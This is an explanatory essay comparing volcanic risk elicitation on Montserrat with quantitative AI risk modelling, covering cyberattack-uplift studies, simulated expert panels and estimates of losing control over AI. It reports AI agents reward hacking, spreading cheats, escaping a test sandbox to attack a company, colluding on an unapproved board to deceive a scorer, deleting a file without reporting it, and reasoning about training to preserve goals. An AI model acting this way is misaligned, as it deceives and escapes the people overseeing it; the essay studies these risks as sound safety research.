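Volcanologists have trouble with probabilities too. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, surveyed 95 scientists at volcano observatories in several countries. They asked each scientist for the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years, and how many years it would take for that chance to reach 50%. A scientist who gives a 10% chance within 30 years but a 50% chance within 20 has contradicted themselves, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Among 70 respondents,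 71% gave some kind of inconsistent answer, and some scientists were uncomfortable giving any number.

The survey result supports asking experts the same question in more than one way, as Sheldrake and colleagues did on Montserrat. It does not show that the SAC's probabilities were incoherent, because the survey was informal and not an elicitation for a real crisis.

### Workers in Zone V

The volcano is now quiet, and Discover Montserrat reported in February 2025 that the SAC had estimated the annual risk of death for workers in Zone V at below 3 in a million and called this risk "minimal to negligible". In December 1997 the scientists had estimated an annual risk of 1 in 100 for the evacuated area nearest the volcano, more than 3,000 times higher. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a worker spends only part of the year in the zone and the boundaries have changed.

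The estimate also depends on current levels of access. A worker who spent ten times as long in the zone under the same conditions would face roughly ten times the risk. If ten times as many people worked there for the same hours, each person's risk would stay the same, but a sudden explosion could kill more people at once. Officials who want to open the zone further therefore also need an estimate of societal risk.

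Although the figure was low, the committee recommended that the government assess workplace safety for everyone who works in Zone V and finish its maps of future hazards, starting with falling blocks and pyroclastic flows.

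## How AI risk modellers combine partial models with expert estimates

Like the scientists on Montserrat, AI risk modellers can measure only parts of the process that leads to harm. Their measurements come mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that test what an AI system can do. A benchmark score doesn't measure how much damage criminals would do with the system, so the modellers ask experts to estimate how the two are related. The most developed work concerns misuse, chiefly cyberattacks, and much of it comes from one research organisation, SaferAI.

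### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI began with a pilot in March 2025, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked how much AI would help a criminal group attack a large American company. In their scenario, the group sends targeted phishing emails, installs malware, moves through the company's network and steals data or money. The scenario has six components: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. The pilot covered only one component, the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

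The researchers described the AI's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises from competitions. Each exercise has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest its AI could solve.

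The team invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. They met online for two hours and spent 15 minutes on each exercise. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

| AI available to the group | Chance that the malware step succeeds | Multiple of the chance without AI |
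|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 |
| Leading systems of early 2025 | 30–35% | 1.2–1.4 |
| A system that solves the hardest exercises | 40–65% | 1.6–2.6 |

The components multiply, so if nothing else in the scenario changed, the expected damage would rise by the factor in the last column.

Murray and colleagues listed the experts' wide disagreement as their first finding. They left out two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question. In a panel this small, two people can easily move the average. The team drew a curve through the five points but presented it as an illustration of the trend, not a source of precise probabilities.

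The experts also had to assume that the group could use the AI without restriction. If safeguards denied half of such groups any help, a 65% chance of success with AI would mean an average of 45% across all of them.

### The IDEA protocol and the classical model

The pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the evidence and gives an individual estimate. The experts then compare and discuss their estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, rather than to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

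Under the full protocol, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, along with their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. An expert might answer 20%, 50% and 30%, with 70% confidence. In the classical model, the same expert would have to give the 5% and 95% quantiles. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

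The more important difference is that the classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions, while SaferAI's studies weight everyone equally. SaferAI's later method includes simple calibration exercises as practice for the experts, but the results do not affect the weights. An analyst could combine the two approaches by running IDEA's two rounds and then weighting the second-round estimates by each expert's performance on seed questions.

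Weighting experts equally is easier to defend for best guesses than for ranges, because the main benefit of weighting experts by performance is narrower ranges. Wide ranges are a serious problem in the AI studies.

### From one step to a year's damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the pilot into a method for modelling whole scenarios. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

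The modellers first combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, from which they chose nine. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They defend this preference for forecasts about a year ahead, but it makes the nine scenarios of little use for assessing entirely new kinds of attack.

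Human experts estimated only one of the nine. In it, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group enters through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, on average about $100,000. The modellers split the risk into four factors:

expected annual damage = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

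In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only half, the total would be about five times as high, at $253 million, because the factors are multiplied together.

The modellers then divide the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining entry or moving between computers. Each step has a probability conditional on success in the one before. Five steps at 60% each give an 8% chance of success overall, and five at 70% give 17%, so adding 10 percentage points to every step more than doubles the overall chance. As with event trees, adding steps does not always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model can leave out routes that experts could allow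 for when estimating a broader step.

Next, the modellers estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They draw on crime statistics, threat reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews each scenario. The data are poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often conceal successful attacks. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine figures were right.

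### Linking the benchmarks to the factors

The modellers assign each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, although several scenarios depend on it.

The ransomware scenario had ten factors, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each. That made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so the two rounds required 400 numbers from each expert. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

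In discussion, the experts gave reasons for their estimates. Some thought AI would bring in few new criminals, because a newcomer's hardest task is winning the trust of established ransomware suppliers. One supplier, LockBit, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. AI could automate the slow technical work, but groups might hold back for fear of attracting attention. A better hacking benchmark would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about how criminals behave.

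To apply the estimates to a real AI system, the team had to convert the system's results into a single level of ability. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty. OpenAI's o3 had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the sum past 113, so the team treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

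The human experts had not considered the 14th task, so the team used the hardest task below it that the experts had considered. This task is 13th in the report's text but 16th in its list. If the list is correct, the human estimates for "current" AI assume a stronger system than the team's rule allows. Murray and colleagues point out an error in the opposite direction, toward too weak a system, because BountyBench's public results did not yet include newer ones. The "current" AI in these estimates dates from October 2025 at the latest.

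### What the simulation does with the answers

In each run of SaferAI's Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. On Montserrat, software combined the experts' answers to each question first. The advantage of SaferAI's approach is that it keeps each expert's answers together. An expert who thinks AI will greatly help attackers may give high values for several factors, and mixing answers from different people would hide that pattern.

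One extreme expert can also dominate an equally weighted average. If eight experts expected damage to double and a ninth expected it to rise 100-fold, the median would be a doubling but the mean would be a 13-fold increase. Similarly, in the ransomware scenario, the mean of the human estimates lay above the middle half of the distribution. Seed questions would have given SaferAI some grounds for deciding how much weight to give an outlier.

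The shape of a range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities such as the number of groups, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the distribution fitted to one expert's estimates runs from 100 to 1,500 groups, with a most likely value of 200. Its mean is 400, twice the most likely value. If another expert also gives 200 as the most likely value but a range of 150 to 300, the mean of that expert's distribution is only 208.

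This effect helps explain why current AI unexpectedly reduced the modelled risk in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. Language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates. The reason given in their responses was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, and that change alone lowered the mean. A reader who saw only the final figure might mistake the effect of the narrower ranges for an effect of AI on attackers.

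The simulation also leaves out the randomness in whether particular attacks happen, and varies the factors only to reflect the experts' uncertainty about them. If an attack on a power grid were known to have a 1% chance of happening in a year and to cost $1 billion, the model would give an expected loss of $10 million with no uncertainty, although the actual loss would be either nothing or $1 billion. The Montserrat simulation picked at random which events happened, so it could produce an F-N curve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling these separately. The omission matters less for ransomware attacks on small firms, which are numerous and each do limited harm.

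### Checking experts against one another

Without known answers, the team looked for other signs of good judgement. They reasoned that an expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should be less certain and give a wider range. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the factor, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

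These checks can catch carelessness, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is a flawed test of accuracy because the whole group could be wrong. An expert who confidently and correctly rejected a shared mistake would score badly. The specialists who estimated how many people carried the XMRV virus might have scored well even though they shared a mistake.

Experts can share a bias. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a recent, much-discussed failure may lead experts to overestimate one risk compared with more common but less striking ones.

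### Language models as experts

Asking human experts to estimate hundreds of factors is too slow, so SaferAI also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and a human specialist checked them for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of panel gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the published results, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times as large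 as the increase based on the simulated experts'. The simulated panel also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though it had been told that this system could do everything the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Their method gives a language model several expert roles, collects separate estimates with reasons, has the model summarise the arguments anonymously, and asks each "expert" to revise. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyberattack report.)

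They first tested the panel on questions with known answers. The panel saw various AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, with one missing, and estimated the missing score in a single round. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores.

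This is good evidence that the models can use the information they have, but their task was easier than the one SaferAI set its experts. Most of the accuracy depended on identifying which AI system had the missing score. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. SaferAI's experts had to consider a hypothetical system with no name or record, and to predict its effect on crime rather than its score on another benchmark.

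The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A risk simulation needs ranges as well as best guesses, so accurate guesses alone would not make these panels safe substitutes.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three human elicitations: SaferAI's pilot, its ransomware scenario, and a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on distant forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap in the ransomware scenario to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent when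 they reworded it. Ambiguous questions also affect human panels, such as the one on Kolumbo, but a simulated panel costs very little to rerun. Analysts who reword questions only when the simulated answers disagree with a human panel will make the agreement look better than it is.

### Seed questions in AI research

As of early December 2026, no known AI risk study had scored its human experts on seed questions and weighted them by their scores. Lorenz and Fritz had correct answers against which to check their simulated experts, but combined the estimates using means, medians or equal weights.

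The closest work weights language models answering exam questions rather than people estimating risks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) asked seven models to assign a probability to each answer on multiple-choice questions. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the weighted combination on the rest.

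Their weights are based on the probabilities each model gave to the correct answers, not on Cooke's calibration and information scores. A model's score is the average logarithm of those probabilities, and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. If one model typically gives the correct answer 90% and another gives it 30%, the first gets three times the weight. Cooke's formula at full power produces far larger differences in weight.

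On the harder of two exams, the weighted combination answered 87.8% of questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model did about as well, with 88.0%, but was confidently wrong more often (3.3% of answers, compared with 1.8%). With three similarly strong models, weighting made less difference. Seed questions therefore help most when the experts differ widely in quality. But the seed questions came from the same exam as the target questions, so Zheng and Zhang did not test whether skill on answerable questions carries over to very different ones, as it would have to for an expert on AI misuse.

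### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several developers of the methods under discussion, including Murray, co-wrote the paper, so its long list of weaknesses is partly self-criticism.

The estimates require people who understand both AI and the harm in question, and few do. The shortage is probably worse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because biology has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does. Skilled general forecasters might make up for some of the shortage, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much an AI system would help with one technical step of an attack.

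Murray and colleagues estimate that one scenario can take each qualified expert up to a month of part-time work. By then, a new AI system may have changed what the experts need to estimate. The SAC's assessments also went out of date, but the committee could bring back people who already knew the volcano and the method.

The hardest problem is the lack of true answers to check the estimates against. The catastrophes that the models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and records of even ordinary cyberattacks are unreliable. As AI becomes a normal part of crime, it will also become harder to establish a baseline of what criminals could do without it. Simulated experts do not solve this problem, and Jackson and colleagues point out that their estimates would come from the same kind of AI system whose danger is in question. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions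 and slant its answers.

Analysts can still test parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well novices do on a task with and without an AI system. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before the results of such studies are known. Questions about those results could also serve as seed questions, because they are close to what the experts have to estimate and their answers become known within months. They could show which experts are good at judging AI's effect on a technical task, but not which ones understand how criminal groups choose their targets.

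Adding detail to a model will not necessarily help, because each new factor may be correlated with the others. Five factors have ten possible pairwise correlations, and ten factors have 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simple models and comparing them. Two models could give different estimates of the annual damage but the same answer about which defence would reduce it most, which may be enough for someone deciding what to fund.

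### Numbers and decisions

Aviation has an agreed limit on risk, which the authorities on Montserrat lacked. American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A company might promise extra safeguards if its system gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, without saying what increase in probability would count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion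 in damage, but their summary gives no numerical probability.

The existing AI figures are not ready to be compared with a numerical limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their nine scenarios to make decisions, and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to strengthen first. Even these comparisons need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rest on simulated experts, and the two apparent reductions in risk came partly from the shape of the estimated ranges.

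## Whether the Montserrat procedure could work for loss of control over AI

The Montserrat procedure could already give probabilities for some of the steps that might lead to a loss of control over AI, and analysts could check many of those probabilities within a year. It could not yet give a probability of losing control that officials should rely on. AI researchers have only some of the advantages the volcanologists had: physical models of parts of the process, records of similar eruptions, test questions from their own field, warning signs with a known physical cause, forecasts that came due within months, and a volcano that did not react to being measured.

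The comparison with volcanology does not come from the AI literature. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Jackson and colleagues review five research traditions, and volcanology is not one of them.

### Models of single steps

Nobody can calculate whether an AI system will escape control, but researchers have begun to model how systems develop unwanted behaviour. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so cheating can become more common if it earns high scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by a team led by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, presents a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or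 less common. The team verified the method on several training set-ups and models.

Apollo's framework is a partial model, like the conduit models at Montserrat, which described how magma reached the surface but not where the dome would collapse. The framework describes how a trait spreads during training, but not what a system with that trait would do in use or whether people could stop it.

AI researchers can also run large experiments, which volcanologists cannot do with an eruption. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, built on six leading models, to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat,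 94% cheated when it had been accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At these rates, about 6% of all agents would cheat if one in ten had such a neighbour, and 23% would if half did. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate cheating in a group.

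An event tree needs a reasonably complete list of branches as well as conditional probabilities like these. The Montserrat scientists could base their list of hazards on what other volcanoes had done. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify most failures in advance, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in an open-ended number of ways, some of which hide the error.

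### Past cases

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so the available records concern lesser incidents. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reported in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

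In such cases AI systems acted against their operators' intentions, but loss of control also requires that people cannot correct or stop them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR judges that a rogue system would need abilities well beyond those it has observed to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

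A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That percentage is not a base rate, because people post about failures and rarely about tasks that went well. If the reports came from 100 million tasks, about one task in 800,000 ended in severe harm, but if they came from 10 billion, it was about one in 80 million. The number of tasks is unknown, whereas volcanologists could divide the number of very large eruptions by the number of volcanoes.

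### Warning signs

Low-frequency earthquakes worried the Montserrat scientists because they accompany moving magma and gas. AI researchers can measure possible warning signs too, and often more precisely than volcanologists can. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, lists cheating under the heading of loss of control. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often the agent cheated. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan's tracker and Faisal's article give these rates:

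| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Estimates of how often AI models cheat are very uncertain and vary between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs on the institute's hacking tasks.

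Even an exact rate of cheating would not give the probability of harm, which also depends on the fraction of cheats that grow into serious incidents. Gray Swan's test does not measure that fraction. Suppose people start a million runs a day with a system that cheats in 0.8% of them, or 8,000 a day. There would be a serious incident almost every day if one cheat in 10,000 grew into one, but only every three or four years if one in 10 million did. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes a similar point about capability scores, which are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

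Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a different kind of sign in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reviewing ordinary tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect the training of future models. In some transcripts it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a system with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, and so keep those goals.

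To turn this sign into a probability with a Bayesian network, an analyst needs to know how common it is in systems that would later resist control and in systems that would not. Aspinall's network for the volcano implied such a pair of figures for low-frequency earthquakes. Nobody has these figures for AI. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% chance that a system is dangerous. If 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones show the sign, seeing it raises the chance to about 30%. If 60% of harmless ones show it, the chance rises only to about 7%. Dangerous systems might also hide their reasoning. If that made the sign more common in harmless systems, seeing it should lower the estimate.

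Researchers could begin to measure these frequencies by deliberately training some systems to have hidden goals and comparing them with ordinary ones, although artificial cases may not resemble real ones. They could also check whether the models that cheat most in tests later cause the highest number of serious incidents per million tasks. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, which suggests a causal link.

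### How AI forecasters have scored

Between June and October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term dangers to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

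Forecasters did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across these three questions and a fourth, about an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

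These results show that AI seed questions can separate forecasters by performance, but that weighting cannot fix an error nearly all of them share. If nearly every estimate is too low, the weighted combination will be too low as well. Forecasters shared an error of this kind about the XMRV virus, when nearly everyone was too confident.

Benchmark questions are also weak seeds because Cooke's calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, and one unexpected advance in AI can raise the results on many benchmarks at once. Suppose an expert's medians are too low, so that of 20 true answers, 1, 3, 15 and 1 fall in the four intervals. The calibration score is 0.033, which is poor. But if the 20 questions provide only as much evidence as five independent questions, the score should be about 0.54, and the expert may just have been unlucky once.

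The tournament's organisers found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and views of the long-term risks. This matters for the Montserrat procedure because seed questions change an answer only if the experts who do well on them disagree with those who do badly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the experts and superforecasters together, but the two groups did not converge. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, the superforecasters' was about 0.4%, and three years of results have not shown which group to believe.

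Better seed questions would be closer to the target. The ones on Montserrat were not very close either. AI researchers can write questions for particular steps and often learn the answers quickly:

| Step | Possible seed question | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces cheating | In what share of runs will a developer's next model cheat on Gray Swan's test? | When Gray Swan publishes the result |
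| Cheating spreads between agents | What share of 256 agents will cheat if they cannot see rejected cheats? | After the experiment |
| Cheating leads to serious incidents | How many agents will disable a monitor in METR's next year of records? | After a year |
| People fail to stop the agents | How long will staff take to shut down every copy of an agent in an unannounced drill? | After the drill |

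Questions like those in the last row would be especially valuable because most AI forecasting is about the capabilities of AI systems, and loss of control also depends on how people can respond. A drill with a cooperative system would still be easier than a real emergency.

The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters that could answer such questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of near-term results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The SAC could compare its scientists' forecasts from many meetings with the volcano's behaviour. An AI panel could build a similar record in a few years, but only for the steps that have happened.

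### A hazard that reacts to measurement

Unlike a volcano, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being measured. Researchers at OpenAI found that by the end of a training phase aimed at improving capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that they could not easily tell whether it thought it was in a test. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, or it might wrongly conclude that the testers want it to obey dangerous instructions, and so look worse than it is. Because the results can be distorted in either direction, analysts cannot correct for the effect by simply adding a safety margin.

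People's reactions to warnings also make AI forecasts harder to score. When the authorities on Montserrat evacuated a valley, they changed how many people a collapse would kill but not the chance of the collapse, so the scientists could still score that forecast. If an AI developer retrains a system because of a warning, the hazard changes. The forecaster can instead estimate what would happen if the developer released the system unchanged, but nobody can check that estimate if the developer heeds the warning.

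AI systems also change much faster than the volcano at Montserrat, where the magma stayed much the same for 15 years. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A forecaster's record with one generation of systems may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the next.

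### Multiplying uncertain steps

The best-known attempt to break the risk into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered the period up to 2070 and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
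| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than flawed ones that still seem worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
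| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first put the total probability at about 5% and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The estimate follows one path through an event tree, so readers can change a single premise and see the effect on the total. AI progress since then has made the first two premises much more likely. If both were certain and the other premises kept their original probabilities, the total would be about 10%.

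Eleven reviewers gave their own overall probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77%, nearly four million times as much. The median was 2%, but two very high estimates raised the average to about 16%. Nobody had tested the reviewers on seed questions, so an analyst would have had no basis for trusting one more than another. Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who split an argument into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability.

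Even moderate disagreement about each step produces a huge range in the final estimate. If experts judge four steps to have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, the product could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 16. Dependence between the steps also matters. If every value between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely and the four vary independently, the average product is 0.8%. If the four values are always equal, it is 1.6%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies.

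Scored forecasts could narrow the range, but only for the probabilities they cover. If good evidence limited all four probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.3, the highest product would be only five times the lowest. If it limited only two of them, the highest would still be 56 times the lowest. On Montserrat, the scientists could often base at least one factor on measurements, such as wind records or the share of people whom past flows had killed.

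An expert can avoid the multiplication by judging the whole risk at once. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, did so in November 2026 when he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. But "high" could mean 20% or 80%, so nobody can score the statement or enter it in a calculation.

Putting a number on "high" would help less than one might expect, because years without a takeover are weak evidence against a high estimate. If "high" means 50% over three years, the chance is about 21% a year. Someone who starts out thinking this estimate and one of 0.1% a year are equally likely to be right should still give the higher one a 44% chance of being right after one year without a takeover, and 33% after three. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to check the estimates against the outcome.

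### An event without precedent

The Montserrat scientists also gave a probability for an explosion far larger than any known at their site, because leaving it out would have meant treating it as impossible. The same argument applies to AI, because governments and companies already decide how much to spend on preventing a loss of control, which depends on some view of how likely that is, even if nobody writes down a number. A formal procedure would at least expose the reasons for that view, and each year's results on the earlier steps would show which experts had judged them well.

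This is a good reason to ask for a number, but the number may still be too uncertain to act on. The explosion was only one of the dangers on Montserrat, and the case for evacuating the most exposed inhabited area did not depend on it. An assessment of loss of control over AI would be entirely about an unprecedented event. Experts could do well on every question about cheating and still be wrong about whether people could shut the systems down.

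The volcanologists also had worldwide statistics to start from. They still relied heavily on judgement, but anyone who put the chance of such an explosion within six months at 10% would have had to explain why it was 7,500 times the figure for an average volcano. Carlsmith's reviewers had no such starting point, and more discussion or better weighting would not supply one. This helps explain how their estimates could differ by a factor of millions.

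Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about how governments respond in an emergency, so a high weight earned on benchmark questions should not apply to questions about that response. Analysts could use performance weights only for steps with closely related seed questions and weight the experts equally for the rest. Even with equal weights, analysts would still benefit from asking the experts for ranges.

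Such an assessment could publish the result for each tested step instead of only a single total. Developers could use those results even while the final probability remained unknown. For example, Vaid's experiments suggest that rejecting a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. A developer could ask experts to estimate how much hiding rejected cheats would help, run the experiment, and score their estimates against the result.
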